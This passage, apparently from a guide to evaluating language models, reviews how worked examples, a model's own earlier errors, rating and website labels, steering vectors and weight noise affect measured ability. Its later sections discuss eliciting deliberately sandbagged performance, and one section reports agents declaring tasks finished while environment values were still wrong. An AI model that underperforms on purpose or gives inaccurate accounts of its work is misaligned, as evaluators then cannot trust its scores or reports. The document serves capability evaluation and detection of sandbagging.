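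The example solutions were of high quality, so these losses did not come from imitating a weak author. Wang and colleagues found that the models sometimes mistook a similar question for the same one and copied steps that did not apply. In one case, a model took a method for splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups and used it on a divisibility problem that needed a different approach. In other cases, the example contained a useful strategy, but the model failed to apply it. Removing the examples after the model wrote its reasoning and before it answered recovered some of the loss, but the models still did best with no examples.

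Correct examples can also lower accuracy when they differ from the test items. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote examples for a film-review sentiment task, changing "I can say" to "I can't say" and updating the labels so that every example was still correct. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score with no examples. Across this and two reasoning tasks, the losses were larger for smaller models, harder tasks and higher shares of rewritten examples. Evaluators therefore need to check that examples are both correct and similar to the test items.

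### When the model's own errors become examples

On a long task, a model's own earlier errors can act as bad examples in the context and raise its error rate, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 5 and "grape" is −4, the model should answer 5 after "apple" and then 1 after "grape".

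Most of the models Sinha and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. They measured accuracy on each turn by checking only whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so one wrong total did not make every later turn count as wrong.

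The decline could have come from the growing length of the context rather than from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that had a chosen error rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers in the history. Since the length stayed the same, the errors must have caused this further loss.

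Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories, but scale did not reduce the effect of errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the error rate in the history rose. This fits the mixture account, but it does not rule out a simpler tendency to continue whatever pattern the history contains.

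Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to complete tasks rather than continue text. They also suggest that the models approached each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context and introduced new mistakes.

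A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, also helped. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer with smaller windows. This works for the task because the model needs only the latest total and the dictionary for the next step. In a programming job, a test result from turn 3 may still matter at turn 80, and a short window would remove it.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They did not rerun those tasks with a corrected history, so some of the agents may have repeated a mistake because they could not solve that step.

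### How small error rates add up

If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and one error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A small rise in the error rate per step therefore makes a large difference to a long task:

| Error rate per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
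|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 138 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 5% | 23 |

An evaluator who runs several tasks in one session could underestimate the model on later tasks, because earlier mistakes left in the context can make new ones more likely. If those mistakes raise the per-step error rate from 1% to 2%, the chance of finishing a 100-step task without an error falls from 37% to 13%. The evaluator might conclude that the model can't do the task, even though it would have scored much higher in a fresh session.

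Within a single task, the harm from self-conditioning depends on whether one mistake is enough to fail. If it is, self-conditioning can't lower the success rate, because it begins only after that mistake. But suppose the model can make up to two mistakes in 100 steps and still pass. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, it passes 92% of the time. If the rate rises to 3% after the first mistake, it passes only 69% of the time. Evaluators should therefore look for self-conditioning mainly in tasks that allow recovery or give partial credit.

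### Separating repeated errors from new ones

A model can give a long run of wrong answers after making only one mistake. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows this with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model had to process a new record, recognise whether its code had appeared before, and increase a counter by one. The main test ran Qwen3-8B 20 times with thinking mode off and scored each part of the step separately.

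Error rates differed across the parts of the task. The model made its first duplicate-recognition error at a rate of 0.19% per step up to step 200 and 1.1% per step after that. It missed codes it had seen long before and mistook new codes for old ones. Errors in processing the current record showed no clear change, and the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. A single score per step would have hidden this difference. Self-conditioning does not fully explain the rise in duplicate errors, since the rise also appeared in steps with no earlier error of any kind, though that comparison rests on few errors.

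Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. If the true count was 101 and the history contained 111, the next answer was 112. The model was still adding one correctly, so its error rate had not risen, but an evaluator who compared each counter only with the true value would record a new error at every step.

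When an accurate reminder of the count preceded every message, the model returned to the correct value within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, where irrelevant text before each message disrupted the counter, Serval gave the correct count once, after the first error. The counter never recovered in 5 of the 15 runs with an error, and in 4 others it recovered for at least five steps before failing again. With a reminder at every step, the counter never failed. These results come from one small model and a very simple counter, but they suggest that a corrected value can lose its effect if the history still contains many wrong ones.

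### Cleaning a history when the error has had effects

Sinha and colleagues could change the history freely because the task had no consequences outside the conversation. An agent's mistake may leave a wrong database entry, a damaged file or a sent email. Deleting the mistake from the history does not undo these effects, and the agent may no longer have a record of them.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, varied the history and the state of the environment separately. They saved tasks partway through, so that a model could continue many times from exactly the same point. In the first experiment, an agent had filled in part of a plan with a wrong value. The researchers left the wrong value in place and gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 one of four histories:

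| History | Remaining targets correct |
|---|---|
| Original history with the error | 50.1% |
| Original history plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original history plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| History falsely showing that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The falsified history looked clean and contained the correct value, but the models did worse with it than with the original error. A model may not return to a step that appears complete, but that does not explain why the models also did worse on other parts of the plan.

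The note supplied the answer, so its 15-point gain does not measure hidden ability, and a capability test should not count the result as the model's own performance. Most of the gain came from the entry that the note corrected. In another experiment, a note that identified the wrong action and value without giving the right one had no clear effect. The full note also differed from the falsified history in its position and apparent author, so truthfulness alone does not explain the 22-point gap between the effects of the two edits.

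The second experiment used everyday computer tasks in which an agent had just written something to a database. The researchers either kept the change or undid it, and told the next model that the write had succeeded or failed. These are the rates at which the two models completed the whole task:

| | Told that the write succeeded | Told that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Change present in the database | 48.8% | 38.5% |
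| Change absent from the database | 28.5% | 45.4% |

In both situations the models did better with the true message. After a false report of success, they could leave necessary work undone. A false report of failure often led them to duplicate work. In tasks where the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the row again in 51% of attempts, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The messages also differed in detail, which may account for some of the effect. When the experiment was repeated with six more models, four clearly showed the same overall pattern.

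Removing old errors is therefore safest when they have no lasting effects, or when the evaluator also restores the environment to its state before the error. If the effects remain, the history needs to describe them. Failed attempts can also be informative. Pakhomov and colleagues describe experiments by Gumaan with much smaller models, in which deleting a failed action and trying again led the agent to repeat that action more often.

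### Choosing and testing examples

For a current reasoning model, the evaluator should start with no examples and use instructions to specify the task and answer format. If the format is hard to describe, one short example with an invented question may be enough. The evaluator should verify both the reasoning and the final answer in each example by running the code, redoing the calculation or asking a specialist.

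The examples should resemble the test items in subject, wording and difficulty, but not so closely that the model can copy a solution. Matching the difficulty is a precaution, since none of these studies tests whether easy examples lead a model to give weaker answers than it could. The evaluator can prepare several sets of examples and choose among them by testing each on separate tuning items.

To measure the effect of the examples, the evaluator should run the same test items under three conditions:

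- no examples;
- correct examples;
- the same examples with flawed answers or reasoning.

The flawed examples should have the same questions, format and approximate length as the correct ones. If the model scores 70% without examples, 74% with correct ones and 61% with flawed ones, the flawed examples lower its score by 13 points compared with correct examples and by 9 compared with no examples. If correct examples lower the score, the evaluator should remove them.

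As with insecure code, the kinds of error a model makes help show whether it is copying the examples or working less carefully in general. If every flawed example contains a sign error and only sign errors become more common, the model has probably copied a pattern. The evaluator should also test examples with unrelated mistakes, because the model may follow a consistent mistake as if it were a new rule.

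### Restarting a long task

An evaluator can test for self-conditioning by saving a task at a fixed point and continuing it several times with different histories. One continuation should keep the original history, and another should replace it with a short, accurate summary. If the environment allows it, a third should return both the history and the environment to a point before the first error. Every continuation should have the same number of remaining steps.

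The evaluator should write the summary from the state of the files, databases and other tools, not from the agent's account. In 1,350 runs that Pakhomov and colleagues used as a source of test cases, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases a value in the environment was still wrong even though a tool had confirmed it as set. The summary should list what is complete, what remains and which attempts failed, but leave out any answers the agent has not found. On a very long task, the scaffold may need to repeat the current state at each step.

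A restarted run also gives the model another chance, which can raise the score even if the old history did no harm. If a model succeeds on 40% of first attempts and each failure gets one independent retry, the combined success rate is 64%. To measure the effect of the cleaner history, the evaluator should compare the restarted runs with runs that continue from the same point with the original history. Restarting only the failed runs also requires knowing which runs failed, which an agent in normal use may not know.

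The evaluator should report the single-run score and the restarted score separately, with the number of restarts, what triggered them and the full text of any summary. The single-run score shows how the agent performs without help, but the restarted score is better evidence of what the model can do, provided the summary did not supply part of the solution.

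## Asking for stronger work with ratings and source labels

Besides worked examples, a prompt can contain a label that describes the work to come, such as a chess player's rating or the address of a reference website. Researchers use the term "metadata conditioning" for training or prompting a model with such labels. A label can improve a model's work if it usually accompanied better work in the training text and the model learned the connection. In models trained to use them, labels have controlled playing strength in chess and raised some test scores by several points. They have had much less effect in models without such training, and there is little evidence about current assistants.

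### Ratings in chess records

Chess players usually store games in a text format called Portable Game Notation (PGN), in which the moves follow a short header. This header comes from a prompt that researchers have used to get strong play from language models:

```
[White "Magnus Carlsen"]
[Black "Garry Kasparov"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]
```

Carlsen and Kasparov are former world champions, and the last two lines give their Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

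$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 1800 should score 99% against one rated 1000. If a model can play at 1800 but the prompt leads it to play at 1000, an evaluator will underestimate it by 800 points.

In the mixture account, a good predictor can infer the author's skill almost directly from the rating. Suppose 70% of players rated 2800 would find the winning move in some position, but only 10% of those rated 1000. After a header that gives White's rating as 1000, an accurate predictor plays the winning move 10% of the time, however well it could play after a different header.

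The moves in a chess game are also evidence of the player's skill, just as bugs in code are evidence of the programmer's, so a few blunders can affect the model's play more than a high rating in the header. An evaluator who adds a header with grandmaster ratings to a badly played game may see little improvement.

Headers can also contain a result, and "0-1" means that Black won. If the evaluator leaves that line in and asks the model to play White, the continuation that best fits the header is one in which White loses.

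### What changing the header did

In September 2023, Carlini reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a new OpenAI model, could play chess although nobody had designed it for the game. Until then, people had mostly shared examples of ChatGPT making absurd and illegal moves. A forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, puts the instruct model at about 1800 to 2000 Elo "when prompted correctly". Carlini's prompt was a game record with a grandmaster header. The result does not show how much the names and ratings in the header contributed, and the record format may have mattered more.

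Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, provide a comparison. They gave the same model positions from human games and counted how often its move matched the one the human had played. One prompt used the grandmaster header above. Another left out the names and gave the players' actual ratings and the time limit. These are the percentages of matching moves:

| Source of the games | Grandmaster header | Actual ratings and time limit |
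|---|---|---|
| Online games, players rated 900 to 1100 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| Online blitz games | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| Over-the-board games | 55.3 | 55.1 |

(For the over-the-board games, the researchers added 500 points to every rating because online ratings run higher.)

With the accurate header, the model matched the online players' moves about 1 percentage point more often than with the grandmaster header. The accurate header made no clear difference in the over-the-board games. The small gap suggests that the grandmaster header did not greatly change the model's play. With that header, the model chose the same move as players rated around 1000 in 43.4% of positions, compared with 32.5% for a network from the strong chess program Leela Chess Zero.

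Matching a human's move does not measure playing strength, since a better move than the human's counts as a miss. The headers also differed in names and time limit, not only in ratings. To find out whether the grandmaster header raises playing strength, an evaluator would have to have the model play full games with each header against the same opponents.

A more direct test of the rating comes from Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*. They took an open model with about 3 billion parameters and trained it further on chess books, forums and millions of game records, most of them with ratings. The records covered ordinary online players, professionals and chess programs. The researchers then asked the model for moves at different levels and scored each move by how often it had led to a win in real games:

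| Elo rating in the prompt | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

Each score has a margin of about 1 point, and random moves score about 50. Raising the rating by 2,000 points therefore had no clear effect. The model had learned a good deal of chess, since it could track the pieces' positions in most games. Feng and colleagues suggest that it had learned an average way of playing instead of a separate one for each level, perhaps because the training put too little emphasis on the ratings. Win rates measure move quality only roughly, so the test may have missed a small effect.

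A different addition to the prompt helped ChessGPT much more. On positions where one move gives checkmate, its base version found the move 26.5% of the time with the plain prompt and 71.4% when the prompt ended with a note that checkmate in one was possible. The note imitated the comments in annotated games, but it also gave the model information about the position, so the gain does not show that the model was imitating a better player.

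The form of a label matters too. Siu and Istead gave ChessGPT's base version the same ratings and time limit, once in an English sentence and once in a PGN-style header. The header produced more matches on all three sets of online games, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. On the over-the-board games, the English prompt did 6.5 points better, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers left out each game's first ten moves (five by each player). The English prompts for those games could name the opening, which would help a model guess the first few moves.

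### Models that learned to follow a rating

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a model called Allie that receives both players' ratings at the start of every training game. They could have used a separate symbol for every rating, but there would have been few games for each, and the model would have had to learn that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Instead, they used one learned vector for a weak player, rated 500, and one for a strong player, rated 3000. Every other rating is a blend of the two. For a player rated k, the vector is

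$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

A rating of 1000 gives γ = 2000/2500 = 0.8, so the label is 80% weak and 20% strong.

Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million online games, chosen to include roughly equal numbers from each rating range. They then tested it on a public website against people rated from 1000 to 2600, with its rating label set to match each opponent's. Over 7,483 games, the best version's strength differed from its opponents' by 49 Elo points on average.

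That version also used search, exploring possible future moves before choosing one. Versions without search matched their opponents less well, especially at ratings around 2500. Strong players probably choose some moves by calculating far ahead, which a network may be unable to reproduce in a single step. If so, a better label would not help, and an evaluator would need to give the model more time or better tools.

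Siu and Istead's system, UniMaia, takes the rating from an English prompt and uses it to adjust a chess network. Its move probabilities changed fairly smoothly as the stated rating rose. But when the prompt gave a rating far below 600, the system partly returned to stronger play, because its training games included no players rated below 600 and so gave it no examples of very weak play.

UniMaia was also sensitive to wording. In one position, "Play the Alapin Sicilian" made that opening's defining move the most likely, but "Open with the Alapin Sicilian" made a different move more likely. About a third of the training instruction templates began with "Play", and none began with "Open". Even adding a full stop to a prompt could noticeably change the probabilities.

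### Website addresses as labels

Outside chess, few texts come with a rating of their author, but almost every web page has an address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to use it. For the first 90% of training, the researchers put the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They trained the model to predict the document but not the domain name. In the last 10%, they left the domain names out so that the model would also work without them. They call the method MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown.

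The main experiment compared two models with 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. The researchers ran both models on ten standard tests, using prompts that contained five worked examples, with or without a web address. They invented a suitable address for each test, such as one for a fact-quiz site, and did not try out alternatives on the test questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

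| | Without an address | With a suitable address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| MeCo | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Training with addresses raised the average score by 1 point even when the test prompt had no address. The ordinary model gained the same amount from 50% more training data. Adding a suitable address to the prompt raised the average by another 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for the ordinary model.

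Chance could account for the 0.5 points. The ten tests had at most 10,000 questions in total. If the address changed whether the answer was correct on 10% of them, the standard error would be at least 0.3 points. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind.

The effect was larger without worked examples. Gao and colleagues gave the MeCo model two real addresses, one belonging to the trivia site Fact Monster and the other to 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts:

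| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, Fact Monster's address raised the score by 6.2 points and 4chan's lowered it by 1.1. With about 1,000 questions, chance is unlikely to explain the gain but could explain the loss. The main evidence that 4chan's address did harm is that scores fell on all four tests.

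Worked examples probably reduce the address's effect because they already show what kind of text should follow. An evaluator who uses good examples should therefore expect a label to help less.

These gains do not show that the model inferred a more skilled author, because a trivia site differs from a forum in its subjects and its short question-and-answer format as well as in how often its answers are right. To isolate the effect of accuracy, an evaluator would need labels for two sources with the same subjects and format but different accuracy. Gao and colleagues also found that web addresses turned into meaningless codes worked in training, and concluded that the labels mainly serve to group documents from the same source. Such a code can work for a source the model has seen, but an invented address can work only by resembling familiar ones.

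An ordinary model can also learn something about addresses, since they appear in the text of many web pages. When the researchers had both models write freely, each produced less toxic text after Wikipedia's address than without it, and the reduction was larger in the MeCo model.

### When training with labels does harm

A model that always sees a label in training may come to depend on it. Gao and colleagues trained another version with addresses throughout, then tested it without them. Its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than the ordinary model's on ARC-Easy and 13.9 points lower on ARC-Challenge. MeCo therefore ends with a period of ordinary training.

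*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this dependence with an artificial language. Rules build each sequence of symbols in five stages, with two versions of the rules at each stage, so there are 32 possible grammars. Labels identify which version applied at one, three or all five stages. Half of the training sequences had labels, while a comparison model was trained without labels.

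At test time, no model received any labels. The researchers gave each one the beginning of a sequence and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Stages labelled in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
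| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels, so those models had apparently not identified which grammar applied. With longer beginnings, both the classifiers and the models recovered.

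The labels identified the grammar in half of the training sequences, so the models had less need to infer it from a few symbols. Their average prediction error on unlabelled sequences was no higher than the comparison model's, so a developer looking only at that average would have missed the failure. The models' error was substantially lower when labels were present.

This may help explain why MeCo did well without addresses, since the main tests included five worked examples, which gave the model plenty of context. The artificial language is far simpler than real text, and its labels determine the rules exactly, so the size of the loss does not carry over to ordinary models. But the result suggests that an evaluator could underestimate a model trained with labels by asking a short question without the usual label, which might leave the model unable to tell what kind of text to produce. The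 evaluator could fairly correct for this by giving longer instructions or including the label.

### Asking for more than the training text contains

Asking for a rating of 4000 may not bring better play, even if 2500 brings better play than 1500. Allie's formula gives a vector for ratings above 3000. At 3500, for example, γ is −0.2, so the vector is 1.2 times the strong one minus 0.2 times the weak one. But no training game had such a label, so the model never learned what it should predict. It might play slightly better, about the same, or worse.

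An exceptional label can also change the kind of author that the model predicts. In ChessGPT's training data, the professional players had ratings between 2000 and 2800, while the chess programs had ratings between 2800 and 3700, so a rating of 3500 calls for a computer's play. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) raises a related concern about text. If a prompt calls for work that no human could plausibly have written, a good predictor may treat an AI system as the likely author and imitate the output it expects from that system, which might have harmful aims. The paper therefore advises against asking a predictive model for abilities far beyond those of humans.

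Labels that describe a result instead of the author's skill can also mislead, because a good result may come from luck. Return-conditioned models learn from records labelled with the total reward that followed, and developers then prompt them with a high reward. Suppose a safe choice always earns 50 points, while a gamble earns 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every record labelled 100 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 100 points will always gamble and earn 10 on average, while a model asked for 50 will earn 50. Luck affects a chess rating less because the rating summarises many games.

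A model can still do better than any one of the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a network trained on human games played above the level of those games when researchers sampled its moves at a low temperature. A low temperature can help because weak players often make different mistakes. If 40% of them find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among four mistakes, a model that always picks the most common move will always find the best one. Evaluators should therefore check whether a lower temperature raises the score before trying an extreme label.

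### What is known about current assistants

None of these experiments tested a frontier assistant from 2026. The models in the two website experiments and the artificial-language study had only been pre-trained. The chess evidence on chat models is from 2023 and 2024 and is mostly about prompt format. Zhang and colleagues say that the game-record prompt does not suit OpenAI's chat models. *Rauno's Shortform* collects reports that chat versions of GPT models play much worse than the base and instruct versions, partly because GPT-4 often lost by proposing illegal moves. The gap was smaller in other companies' models.

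Prompts without a rating recovered some of that loss. Willison (2024), a software developer, describes experiments in which three examples of positions and valid moves greatly improved play. Having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one also helped. Neither method implies a stronger player, so the original prompts probably made it hard for the models to follow the game.

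Labels probably affect assistants less than base models. A base model has to continue the document that a header begins, whereas an assistant receives the header in a user's message, which post-training has taught it to answer as the Assistant. Expert roles in plain language, which resemble labels, also seldom raise the scores of current models. Researchers can also alter a chess network's activations to change the skill level it infers, as the next section describes.

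A label's effect also depends on how the training data was selected, which developers seldom describe in detail. Willison quotes a passage in which OpenAI disclosed that the chess records in GPT-4's pre-training data included only players rated 1800 or higher. Complete records of weak play would then be rare in its training text, so a header with a rating of 1000 might have little effect. Even without a header, GPT-4's predictions would be based mostly on the games of good players.

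### Choosing a label

Before trying a label, the evaluator should ask the developer whether the training text carried labels, and in what form. If the developer will not say, the evaluator can reasonably try labels that occur naturally in such text, like chess headers or the name of a reference work. The evaluator should copy the usual format exactly and stay within the range of values the training text is likely to contain. The label should not give away the answer or the outcome.

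A small comparison then shows whether the model has learned to use the label. The evaluator runs the same tuning items with no label, a label for a strong source, a label for a weak source, and a control label of the same form that suggests nothing about quality. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Unknown website | 63% |
| Respected reference site | 65% |
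| Site known for careless answers | 58% |

Here the respected site adds 5 points over no label, but an unknown site adds 3, so only 2 of the 5 points can be due to the site's quality. If the scores are about the same in all three cases, as they were across ratings for ChessGPT, the model is probably not using the labels. The evaluator can't tell from that result whether the model is capable of more, and should try another method.

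The evaluator needs to score correctness or playing strength, not resemblance to human work. The final comparison between the best label and no label should use items that weren't used to choose the label, and enough of them to detect a gain of a few points.

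## Looking for hidden ability by steering, noise and fine-tuning

A model may have an ability even when no prompt raises its low score. An evaluator who can change the model can look for hidden ability by steering the model's internal activations, adding random noise to its weights (the numbers learned in training), or fine-tuning it on correct answers. Fine-tuning has the best record of recovering hidden ability, often from a handful of examples, but it can also teach the model something new. Noise is the least dependable method. Steering provides the clearest evidence that a model can perform badly because it infers that the player is weak, though this evidence comes only from small chess models.

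### Building a steering vector

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the model has inferred how skilled the author is, its activations should differ in some consistent way between texts by strong and weak authors. To find that difference, the evaluator records the activations at one layer for many texts of each kind, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

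$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{a}_{\text{weak}}$$

The result, v, is a steering vector. During the test, software adds a multiple of it to the model's activations x at the chosen layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

α sets the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model toward weak work. The two groups of texts should match in everything except skill. If the strong texts are also longer, v will partly represent length.

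The evaluator has to try steering at several layers and strengths, because weak steering may do nothing and strong steering makes the output incoherent. This search can inflate the score, just as searching for the best prompt can, so the final comparison needs test items that weren't used in the search.

The test also needs random directions of the same length as the skill vector v, to show that the gain depends on skill and not on disturbing the model. Each random direction should get the same search over layers and strengths. If v were no better than a random direction, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of beating all of 20 random directions. A stricter control shuffles the "strong" and "weak" labels before averaging, so the resulting direction reflects ordinary variation between texts.

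### A chess model that infers a weak player

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million online chess games. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. The models read the moves one character at a time and learned to predict the next one. They were not given the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

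To find out whether the models had inferred the players' skill, Karvonen used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. He first trained the probe to predict White's exact rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 Elo points, but a probe on an untrained network did nearly as well, with an error of 215, because most players were rated between 1550 and 1900 and a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen then trained the probe to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size. The trained model had therefore learned to estimate skill from the moves alone.

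Karvonen built the skill vector from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, using the same turns in both sets. The models then played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Some games began from the ordinary starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the models' win rates in per cent over 5,000 games per condition, counting a draw as half a win.

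| | No steering | Toward strong play | Toward weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, ordinary opening | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, ordinary opening | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The 16-layer model dropped 53 points after the random opening, and the skill vector recovered half of them. Karvonen argues that random moves look like those of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

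This is the clearest known case of an inferred weak player lowering a model's performance. The strange positions that random moves produce may also be harder to play, but the model faced the same kind of positions with and without steering. The vector was the same at every move, so it carried no information about the position, and the extra wins must have come from chess ability the model already had. The vector also helped far more after random openings (26.5 points) than after ordinary ones (2.7 points), as the mixture account predicts if only the random openings suggest weak players. Karvonen suggests that the gain after ordinary openings may also have been small because the model was already playing about as well as it could, given that the average rating in its training games was 1690, above its own level.

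The losses after steering toward weak play are weaker evidence than the gains, because almost any damage to a network can make it play worse. Karvonen checked that more than 98% of moves stayed legal, which rules out only severe damage, and did not report a comparison with random directions. The table shows the best settings found for each case, so luck may explain part of the 2.7-point gain, but hardly any of the 26.5-point gain. The probe was trained on human games, so it may have classified the random openings as low-skill only because they were unfamiliar. Half of the loss remained after steering, and it is unclear whether harder positions or an imperfect vector caused it.

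We cannot infer from this result how large the effect is in current assistants. Karvonen's models had no post-training, so they had not been trained to write as one competent character regardless of what came before. They were trained only on chess games, in which one kind of skill affects every move. Coding agents, by contrast, mostly copied the particular flaws they saw in a project and did not become worse at everything. A comparable vector would be hard to build for most other tasks, because few come with thousands of records labelled by the author's skill.

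### Steering larger models for ability

Research on larger models shows that small internal changes can raise scores, but not that the scores had been lower because the model inferred a weak author. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) froze a model and trained a single steering vector at one layer. For many choices of layer, the vector recovered a substantial part of full fine-tuning's gain on six benchmarks. One vector can store little new knowledge, so much of the gain probably came from using existing abilities differently. But because the vector was trained, the method is closer to a very small fine-tuning run than to a comparison of strong and weak authors.

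Steering can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to skill. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes work in which steering models toward reflection improved their answers, even though the steering direction represented reflection rather than correctness. A model that checks its work more often will catch more errors, whether or not it had been imitating a weak author. An evaluator should compare the length and style of the answers with and without steering.

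Failing to elicit an ability by steering is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A vector computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning version of that model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model, even though the base model's activations already contained that direction. Steering also works better for some behaviours than for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that this depends on how clearly the two groups of activations are separated, which an evaluator could check before running the full test.

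In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switched off some of a model's attention heads instead of adding a vector. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers recorded which heads were active together when the model was told to answer correctly and when it was told to answer wrongly. Then, at the last piece of text before the answer, they silenced the heads whose connections had weakened most.

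When told to answer wrongly, Mistral-24B scored 24.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Silencing the selected heads raised this to 53.0%, while silencing the same number of random heads left it at 22.4%. Qwen3-32B rose from 27.3% to 64.8%, compared with 27.1% for random heads. Across four models, silencing the selected heads lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points. The random heads are a strong control showing that the choice of heads mattered. But the experiment overrode an explicit instruction to fail, which is a different problem from removing the effect of a skill cue.

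None of these studies of larger models tested a skill cue. An evaluator could do so by applying the same steering vector to both versions of a paired test. If steering raises the score by 2 points in the neutral version and 8 in the weak version, it has mostly removed the effect of the cue. If it raises both by 8 points, it has improved performance in general.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights should usually make it worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that a model that underperforms on purpose may be an exception. Noise might disrupt whatever suppresses the correct answers before it seriously damages the underlying ability, so the model's score would rise at first and then fall as more noise was added.

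They added normally distributed noise to the weights and increased its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. With five separate draws of noise, this takes about 500 runs of the benchmark. They summarised the result as an improvement ratio,

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise level. A ratio of 1 means that noise never helped.

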